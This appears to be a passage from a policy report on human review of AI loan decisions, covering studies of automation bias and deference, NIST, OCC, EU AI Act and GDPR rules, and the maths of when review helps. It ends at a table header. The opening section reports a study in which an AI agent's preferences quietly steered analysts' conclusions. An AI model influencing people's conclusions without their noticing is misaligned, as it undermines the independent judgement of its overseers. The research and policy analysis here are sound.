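The evidence that the agent influenced the final recommendation is weaker. A coin flip also set which recommendation the agent preferred, but this shifted participants' recommendations by only 17 points, which could be chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the conclusion mostly through the earlier choices.

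When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If the lender's reviewers behaved similarly, a well-written reason for a refusal would be poor evidence that the reviewer had decided independently.

This is evidence of deference rather than over-reliance. Both options were defensible, so participants lost no accuracy by accepting the agent's choice, and a person with no strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. The agent seems to have improved the work in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws in method or code without AI, compared with 6% with it. But according to the same article, the researchers worry that many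 teams using one model could reach a false consensus because they would all have adopted the same preferences.

The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. Neither seems likely to explain a 72-point difference.

### Whether an AI label makes people defer

People also defer to colleagues, so a study of AI advice alone cannot show how much of the deference is due to the advice coming from an AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI grader. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the lenient version, which had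 one. The teachers then gave their own mark.

Labelling a harsh mark as an AI's made teachers correct it less. Their final marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark of 5 was attributed to a colleague, and 1.58 points when it was attributed to an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%.

For lenient marks, the average distance was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

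The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the number, yet harsh marks attributed to a colleague still ended up 1.38 points off, almost half of the original three-point error. The suggested mark of 5 probably influenced many teachers under either label. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggested mark, so it cannot show how large that influence was.

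It is less clear why a harsh AI mark was more persuasive. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people interpret strictness as competence. In the paper's statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred because they thought the AI was more able. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise, and Goulas and colleagues treat this part of the evidence as suggestive.

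A harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal at the lender. The experiment gives some reason to check whether reviewers leave the AI's wrongful refusals uncorrected more often than its wrongful approvals, although marking an exercise in a survey is very different from deciding on a loan.

### When people discount the AI instead

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because an algorithm produced it, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. It is one cause of under-reliance.

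Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the case that the AI lacked, or both. The case information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists made two mistakes, neither of which requires a dislike of machines. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, which they often are not. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect disease because of the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people with separate evidence.

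To identify algorithm aversion, researchers have to compare how people respond to an algorithm's advice and to equally good advice from a person. In some comparisons, people follow the algorithm more readily, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a 2019 study by Logg and others in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice. The two figures come from different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

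People seem more likely to resist an algorithm when they are already confident in their own answer. The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, whether or not the AI was right. Those who had been more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less. Seeing the system fail can also make people less willing to follow it, as it did with Manzey and colleagues' students.

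Resistance may also depend on whether people think a machine can understand the case. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students. Among those who explained their reservations in a comment, three in four raised moral or ethical blind spots, such as the AI's inability to consider illness or a difficult home. Yet teachers in the same survey corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from AI. Similarly, a reviewer who tells the lender that machines should not judge people may still confirm the AI's refusal.

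Aversion and over-reliance can therefore occur in the same workplace, and even in the same person. A loan officer with 20 years of experience might overrule the AI on small businesses, where the officer has firm opinions, and follow it without question on unfamiliar kinds of income. The officer's average rate of following the AI could then look like well-judged reliance.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

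Researchers disagree most about the effect of expertise. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. The pathologists were grouped into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and their reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 with each step up. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also finds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

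Other studies found no such protection. Among the Greek teachers, the label's effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In the Anthropic study, according to IT之家, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. DHInsights, a health technology news site, reports on an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, even though the patients they saw recovered at the same rate without it. The doctors were no better than lay people in an earlier study at spotting errors in an AI's classification of patients.

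The results may differ partly because expertise could help more in some tasks than in others. An experienced radiologist can see that a suggested rating doesn't fit the scan. The teachers already had a list of the correct answers, so their professional knowledge added little, and the analysts faced choices in which neither option was wrong. If this explanation is right, experience helps when it lets a person recognise a particular error, and general seniority helps much less. None of these experiments tested it directly.

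The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when they had less time, and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, a countdown made errors larger but not more frequent. They point out that laboratory pressure usually comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each image. The lender's reviewers face similar pressure, since they have a queue of thousands of applications but no time limit on any single one.

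Reviewers seem to defer to AI more on difficult tasks, especially when the difficulty makes the AI's answer hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians are more likely to defer as it becomes harder to check the answer independently. Goulas and colleagues found a larger label effect among humanities teachers, whose marking usually leaves more room for judgement, although everyone in their experiment had the same kind of answer list.

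That list also shows that reviewers do not always fully correct errors that are easy to check. Counting the correct answers took seconds, but many teachers still left part of the error in place. They had little at stake, since the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers might have counted more carefully if their own students could appeal against the mark.

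## What NIST and the law ask an oversight policy to contain

In the United States, the most detailed guidance on human review is voluntary. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, some of the rules are law, although the EU has postponed those it wrote specifically for AI. None of these texts sets a minimum catch rate, so a lender could satisfy most of them on paper without learning whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

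### Training and roles in the NIST framework

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function contains numbered outcomes for an organisation to aim for. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists these outcomes, states that they are not a checklist, and organisations may choose the ones that suit their needs and resources.

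Two of the outcomes matter most for an oversight policy:

- GOVERN 2.2, or GV-2.2, concerns training. Staff and partners receive training in AI risk management, so that they can do their jobs in line with the organisation's policies.
- GOVERN 3.2, or GV-3.2, concerns roles. The organisation has policies that define who does what in human-AI configurations and in the oversight of AI systems.

People can easily mix up the two numbers. The heading of GOVERN 3 is about workforce diversity, so few readers would look there for a rule on oversight. NIST's online Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions, also lists the outcomes without numbering them.

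A working policy needs to provide both training and authority. Suppose the lender has trained its reviewers well, and one of them notices that the AI is refusing unusually many self-employed applicants. If no policy states who may pause the system, the reviewer will probably correct the files in their own queue and leave the rest. Reviewers who have the authority to overrule the AI but have never learned where it tends to fail will seldom do so, or will do so on the wrong files.

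For GOVERN 2.2, NIST suggests continuing education about the relevant laws, the harm AI systems can do, the organisation's policies and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. People in oversight roles should get different training from technical staff, and the training should cover how people and systems work together as well as the technology. Staff should formally acknowledge their responsibilities. The organisation should also tell them about substantial changes to the system and define routes for raising concerns.

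The advice about changes is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who learned in March that the AI misreads irregular incomes may be wrong about its weak points by July if the supplier replaced the model in June. NIST does not list automation bias among the training topics here, so a lender could follow every suggestion without telling reviewers about it.

For GOVERN 3.2, NIST recommends distinguishing the people who use a system from those who oversee it. At the lender, a reviewer uses the AI's recommendation to decide a case, while the head of credit watches how the system performs across all cases. Each needs suitable training and a different proficiency standard. The Playbook also suggests recording risk information about each human-AI configuration and its outcomes, and making systems easier to explain and interpret.

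NIST also suggests having policies for "known difficulties" in human-AI teams and user interfaces. Automation bias is surely one of these, though NIST leaves the organisation to identify it. The reading list for GOVERN 3.2 includes Ben Green's critique of policies that depend on human oversight, so NIST was aware of doubts about whether the roles it recommends can work.

### Proficiency, documented oversight and the off switch

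Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines how well operators and practitioners must understand the system's performance and trustworthiness, assesses whether they do, and documents the result. Course attendance is weak evidence of proficiency, so the lender might test each new reviewer on 20 old applications with known answers, including some the AI got wrong, and keep the scores.

Under MAP 3.5, the organisation likewise defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight, following the policies it adopted for the govern function. A written procedure can define and document these processes, but assessing them requires some evidence that they work, and a lender that has never measured its catch rate has very little. NIST does not prescribe a measure, but its measure function includes metrics for human-AI configurations among the things organisations should track.

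MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and people with clearly assigned responsibility, to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. The lender would need these if a software update made the AI read annual incomes as monthly ones. It would have to name a person with authority to stop the system and a deputy for when that person is away, and set a threshold for when to act.

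It would also need a fallback. The lender receives about 500 applications each working day. If a loan officer takes 30 minutes to decide one without the AI, stopping the AI for a day creates 250 hours of work. A manager who knows that nobody is available to do that work has a strong reason to delay the stop. The Playbook's suggestions for MANAGE 2.4 include such backup arrangements, along with setting thresholds for switching a system off and preserving records for later investigation.

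### Which "human-AI configuration" NIST means

NIST uses "human-AI configuration" in a broad sense, as the name of a category of risk, and in a third sense in the Playbook. There, the suggestions for GOVERN 3.2 define it as an arrangement in which an organisation explicitly designates AI systems as members of a mainly human team and treats them that way. A lender whose AI only appears as a box on the reviewer's screen might conclude from this definition that part of GOVERN 3.2 doesn't apply to it.

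The 2024 companion volume, the Generative AI Profile, lists human-AI configuration as one of 12 risks. This risk includes over-reliance, algorithm aversion, and inappropriately attributing human qualities to a system.

A policy should define "human-AI configuration", preferably in the broad sense, because the term can name either a risk or a way of organising work. "We will reduce human-AI configuration" makes sense only if the phrase names a risk.

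For MAP 3.4, the Profile also suggests testing people's proficiency separately from the system's capabilities. The lender's AI alone is right in 96% of cases, which means 400 wrong decisions in 10,000. If its reviewers leave 392 wrong decisions, the combined process is about 96.1% accurate. A report with only that figure would look excellent, but the reviewers would account for less than a tenth of a percentage point of it.

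### The revision of the framework, and a new word for AI

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, for public comment. NIST still illustrates the framework with the functions govern, map, measure and manage. The draft can change before it becomes final, so an organisation has no reason to rewrite its policy around it yet.

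NIST may change the numbers of individual outcomes. According to a note on the revision in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. The heading above GOVERN 3.2 begins with those words, so NIST could move or renumber the outcome without changing its substance. The lender's policy should therefore name the version it follows and state each requirement in words, so that "GOVERN 3.2" doesn't end up referring to a different outcome.

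US agencies have used "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI since an executive order in autumn 2026, and NIST's long-standing topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The definition that bank examiners use covers the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It includes even a plain credit-scoring model, since a system does not have to be cleverer than people to count. A lender that operates on both sides of the Atlantic can avoid confusion by stating that "AI" in its policy includes anything a US agency calls SI.

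### What US bank examiners look at

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. Human oversight appears under two of the framework's six headings, as a way to prevent unsafe actions and as part of monitoring and accountability.

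The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the definitions of two kinds of human control. Human-in-the-loop control generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it is used or carried out. Human-on-the-loop control generally means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The suitable level of human involvement depends on factors such as the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the decision can be reversed.

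The on-the-loop definition is in one respect the more demanding of the two. It requires a practical ability to step in, which a person watching 500 decisions a day scroll past may not have. The in-the-loop definition refers to review and approval, and a bank could easily read that as a click. (The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with help from SI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. That is in-the-loop control by its own definition, and as with most such statements, the reader cannot tell how close the review was.)

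The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers, with controls that could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By this reasoning, the lender's AI becomes a more serious risk if it begins to send refusals by itself, even if the model stays the same.

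However, if the classification counts human oversight, a bank could cite its reviewers to justify putting a system in a lower tier and applying weaker controls. If those reviewers confirm everything by reflex, the bank will have relaxed its controls because of a safeguard that doesn't work. An examiner would need evidence of what the reviewers catch before giving the review any weight.

None of this places a duty on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster still considers it a good guide to what examiners may ask about, and most banks will probably treat it that way. The invented lender would come under the OCC only if it were a national bank or another institution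 the agency supervises.

The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. For older kinds of model, such as a conventional credit score, OCC (2026) points banks to separate guidance on model risk. That guidance is not enforceable either, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. US lenders still have binding duties under other laws, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a person took part in the decision.

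Voluntary guidance can also have some indirect legal force. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence if they find a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a comparable framework. Lenders in Texas therefore have a practical reason to follow the Profile, although they can't be fined for ignoring it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. The high-risk rules therefore cover the lender's loan recommendations but may not cover its separate warnings about false documents.

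The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The lender is a deployer if it buys its AI from a software firm, and both a provider and a deployer if it builds the system for its own use.

Article 14 covers human oversight and applies mainly to providers. Paragraph 1 requires them to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It does not require a person to approve each decision, so a system that refuses loans by itself can comply if people can monitor it and step in, although data protection law may still restrict it.

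Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under conditions of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is certainly foreseeable that busy reviewers will confirm recommendations without reading the file. If a court accepted that this was misuse, a provider could not assume that every reviewer would be diligent.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a software firm might program the system to hide its recommendation until the reviewer has opened the payslips, and instruct the lender to limit how many cases each reviewer handles.

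Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The lender's reviewers would need to know, for instance, that it makes more mistakes with irregular incomes.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. The clause singles out systems that give recommendations for people to decide on.
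- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the AI gives an applicant a risk score of 70, the reviewer must be able to find out whether that is high, and what it measures.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Clauses (d) and (e) cover different powers, which the lender can give to different people. A reviewer who can change one refusal may not have access to a stop button.

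Paragraph 5 applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as live facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions in policing, migration and border control. In Skitka's flight simulation, students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone, so adding a second person may not reduce errors. But those pairs did the task together, and two people who check separately may do better.

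### What the lender itself must do

Of the deployer's duties in Article 26, the most relevant to reviewers is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not mention time, but "support" could reasonably include it, since a reviewer with 30 seconds for each file has no real opportunity to use competence or authority. However, a lender that reads the word narrowly might think a telephone helpline is enough.

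Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

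The lender must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision has the right under Article 86 to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

Credit is one of the few private activities for which Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe how the lender will carry out human oversight. It may be the most useful of the Act's required documents to a policy writer, because the lender must set out its human-AI configuration before the system goes live.

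These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A deployer that then breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

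### When a reviewer takes a decision out of the "automated" category

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and already governs the lender's decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

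An exception applies if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a lender's refusals still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on each one. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

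The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused credit to an applicant after receiving a SCHUFA score, which estimates how likely a person is to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted the data, and argued that the decision was the lender's.

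The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which did not understand it, rather than on the agency that did.

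Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily keep the machine's output outside Article 22. But the judgment concerned a score from a separate company, so it doesn't settle how courts should treat a lender that runs its own AI and has staff review the recommendations. "Draws strongly" is also not a precise test.

A high agreement rate would not settle the matter either, because even perfect reviewers at the invented lender would agree with the AI in 96% of cases. A lender therefore has both a legal and a practical reason to keep evidence of how its reviewers decide and what happens when the AI is wrong.

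The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The statute doesn't define the phrase further, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

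The wording of British law has moved closer to the European guidelines, but the law has become more permissive. A UK lender can now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it doesn't use especially sensitive data, such as health records. It must then tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. The lender doesn't have these duties if human reviewers exercise real judgement. If the reviewers are only a formality, the process may still be lawful, but the lender owes applicants these safeguards and may not realise it.

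The right to human intervention has a weakness in both the EU and the UK. People usually invoke it after the AI has refused their application, so the employee who handles the complaint already knows the AI's answer. The Greek teachers who saw a harsh mark before giving their own corrected only part of the error. An employee who rereads an application marked "refused" may be influenced in much the same way.

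### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias. Critics doubt that this will achieve much, because Article 14(4)(b) requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, not that the provider or deployer reduce it.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on the provider and therefore deals poorly with two main causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. They also expect a duty of awareness to be hard to enforce, and they question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk itself.

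Skitka's experiments largely support their doubts, since warning the students reduced only some of their errors. Awareness also doesn't make checking any faster, so a reviewer who knows all about automation bias still has a reason to skip a check that takes more time than it saves.

Enforcement is difficult because an authority can't tell from a single file whether the AI swayed the reviewer. Even if it could, the provider might argue that the reviewer was able to remain aware of automation bias because the manual has a paragraph on it.

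Clause (b) also mentions only over-reliance. A provider that filled its screens with warnings about it could comply and still lead reviewers to overturn so many correct answers that the review did more harm than good.

Defenders of the Act can answer that this kind of detail does not belong in a statute. Researchers still disagree about whether expertise protects people from automation bias and whether time pressure makes it worse, and a rule based on today's findings might be out of date before it applied. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard that includes human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that the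 standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and human-AI interaction.

A good standard could, for example, require providers to test their interfaces on people similar to the eventual reviewers, include some wrong recommendations in the test, and report how many of these the participants caught and how many correct recommendations they changed. This would give "able to remain aware" a measurable meaning, and providers could no longer meet the requirement with only a warning in the manual.

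But standards can fill only part of the gap. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. As the deployer, the lender decides how many files each reviewer handles, whether overrides need a written justification and what happens to reviewers who miss errors. A standard can affect these choices indirectly, because a provider may put a workload limit in its instructions for use, which the lender must follow. However, Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a software firm has little commercial reason to tell customers that its product needs more staff.

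The criticism is therefore strongest for deployers' duties. There the Act relies on the words "competence", "training", "authority" and "support", and no harmonised standard will define them in a way a lender can safely follow. Until courts or regulators interpret those words, the lender's own policy has to provide the detail. The table shows what each text contributes to that policy.

| Text | What it asks for | Of whom | Whether it binds |
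|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.2 and MAP 3.4 | Training in AI risk management; defined and assessed proficiency | Organisations that adopt the NIST framework | No |
| GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 | Defined roles for human-AI configurations and oversight; an oversight process that the organisation assesses and documents | Organisations that adopt the NIST framework | No |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Means of switching a system off, and people responsible for doing so | Organisations that adopt the NIST framework | No |
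| Generative AI Profile (2024) | Managing automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion as risks | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | No, though following it can support a legal defence in Texas |
| US bank examiners' framework (November 2026) | Considering whether human control matches the consequences of failure | Examiners of national banks | No; it sets no expectations for banks |
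| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reviewers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring, logs and notice to applicants | Deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from the same dates |
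| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions outside three exceptions; human intervention on request where the exception is a contract or consent | Organisations that the GDPR covers | Yes, now |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Notice, representations, human intervention and a way to contest significant decisions that lack meaningful human involvement | Organisations that the UK GDPR covers | Yes, now |

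## Choosing which decisions a person should review

An oversight policy has to sort decisions into those the AI makes alone, those a person makes alone and those they make together. The law limits some of these choices for the lender, for example by restricting fully automated refusals in the EU, but the organisation makes most of them itself. Sending every decision to a reviewer can increase the number of mistakes when the system is accurate, even though it seems cautious.

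### What makes a decision worth a person's time

Four features of a decision matter most:

- How much harm a mistake does. Wrongly refusing a €300 overdraft is an annoyance, but wrongly refusing to refinance a family's home loan may cost them the house.
- Whether anyone can undo it. The lender can reopen a refused application, but it rarely recovers money that it has paid to a fraudster. A mistake is also reversible only if somebody notices it, which wrongly refused applicants seldom do.
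- How much time there is. A bank may have less than a second to block a suspicious card payment, so a person can set the rules for blocking but can't approve each block. A loan application can wait a day.
- Whether the person knows something that the AI does not. A reviewer can telephone an employer, or read a creditor's letter that the AI never received.

Harm, reversibility and time show where a good review would be valuable and feasible, but the quality of the review depends mostly on what the reviewer knows. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did better when they had case information that the AI lacked, but not when they had only its predictions. A reviewer who sees the same data as the AI, and is less accurate with it, has little chance of recognising its mistakes, however serious they are. In that case, the lender should improve the system, collect better evidence or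 leave the AI out of the decision, because adding a reviewer would mainly make the process look safer.

### Levels of automation

A decision also has several steps, and a policy can treat them differently. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each step to a different degree, on a scale from 1 to 10.

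| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, only on request, or only when its program selects the case |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

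The lender might collect bank statements at level 10, calculate disposable income at level 7 and send refusals at level 5, which puts the reviewer in the loop. At level 6, the reviewer would be on the loop.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the system's reliability and the cost of its mistakes. This order is useful because even a reliable system at level 5 can leave a reviewer too bored or out of practice to judge what to approve. More automation doesn't always mean less human control, though the scale can give that impression. If the lender automates collecting documents, for example, its reviewers have more time to read them.

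### The break-even rule

To work out which option on the scale produces fewer mistakes, the lender needs to know the AI's error rate *e*, the reviewers' catch rate *c* and their false override rate *f*.

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*. With review, the wrong decisions are the AI errors that reviewers miss, *e* × (1 − *c*), plus the right answers that they spoil, (1 − *e*) × *f*. The total falls only if

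*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the lender's AI is wrong in 4% of 10,000 cases, and its reviewers catch 30% of the wrong recommendations and overturn 2% of the right ones. They correct 120 of the 400 errors but create 192 new ones among the 9,600 right recommendations, so total errors rise from 400 to 472. If reviewers still overturn 2% of the right recommendations, review reduces total errors only when they catch more than 48% of the wrong ones.

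The required catch rate climbs steeply as the AI improves. For reviewers who overturn 2% of right answers:

| AI error rate | Catch rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 4% | 48% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | None is high enough |

A software update that halves the AI's error rate could therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

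Dividing both sides by *f* × *e* gives *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The lender's reviewers need *c*/*f* to be above 24, but rates of 30% and 2% give only 15. Being more sceptical of every recommendation would probably raise both rates, so to improve the ratio the reviewers need something that helps them tell wrong recommendations from right ones, such as a document the AI has not seen.

An average error rate can also hide groups of cases in which review reduces errors. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are self-employed and the AI gets 15% of them wrong, which is 150 of its 400 errors. If reviewers correct errors and introduce new ones at the same rates in every group, they correct 45 errors among the self-employed and create 17. Among the other 9,000 applicants, they correct 75 and create 175. Reviewing only the self-employed would cut the total from 400 errors to 372, and reviewers would check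 only a tenth of the applicants.

### When some errors cost more than others

The rule so far counts every mistake equally. If a wrong AI output costs *M* when reviewers miss it, and a wrong override costs *O*, review reduces the total cost of errors only if

*c* × *e* × *M* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *O*

The lender must also subtract the reviewers' wages from any gain.

For a lender, *M* and *O* swap depending on whether the AI recommended approval or refusal. If it recommended approval, correcting a mistake prevents a bad loan, while wrongly overriding the AI turns away a sound applicant. If it recommended refusal, correcting a mistake gets a sound applicant a loan, while wrongly overriding the AI creates a bad loan.

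Suppose the AI approves 5,000 applications and refuses 5,000, with 200 errors in each group. At the same rates as before, reviewers correct 60 errors and create 96 in each group. If a bad loan costs the lender €2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it €200 in lost profit, the results are very different:

| What the lender reviews | Cost of errors prevented | Cost of errors created | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
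| Approvals | 60 bad loans, €120,000 | 96 wrongful refusals, €19,200 | €100,800 saved |
| Refusals | 60 wrongful refusals, €12,000 | 96 bad loans, €192,000 | €180,000 lost |

A lender that counts only its own money will check approvals and leave refusals to the machine. But a wrongful refusal may cost the applicant much more than the €200 it costs the lender. If the lender counts the applicant's losses and values a wrongful refusal at €2,000, the same as a bad loan, reviewing either group does net harm, since review introduces 96 errors for every 60 it corrects. Reviewing refusals would reduce total losses only if a wrongful refusal were more than 1.6 times as bad as a bad loan. What to review therefore depends partly on whose losses count, and the lender should record the value it gives each kind of error where a regulator or critic can see it.

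### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

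The combinations did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the stronger of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. So the AI usually helped the person, but an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better, on average, using whichever was stronger alone.

The average conceals a sharp split. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, two of which illustrate the split:

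| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
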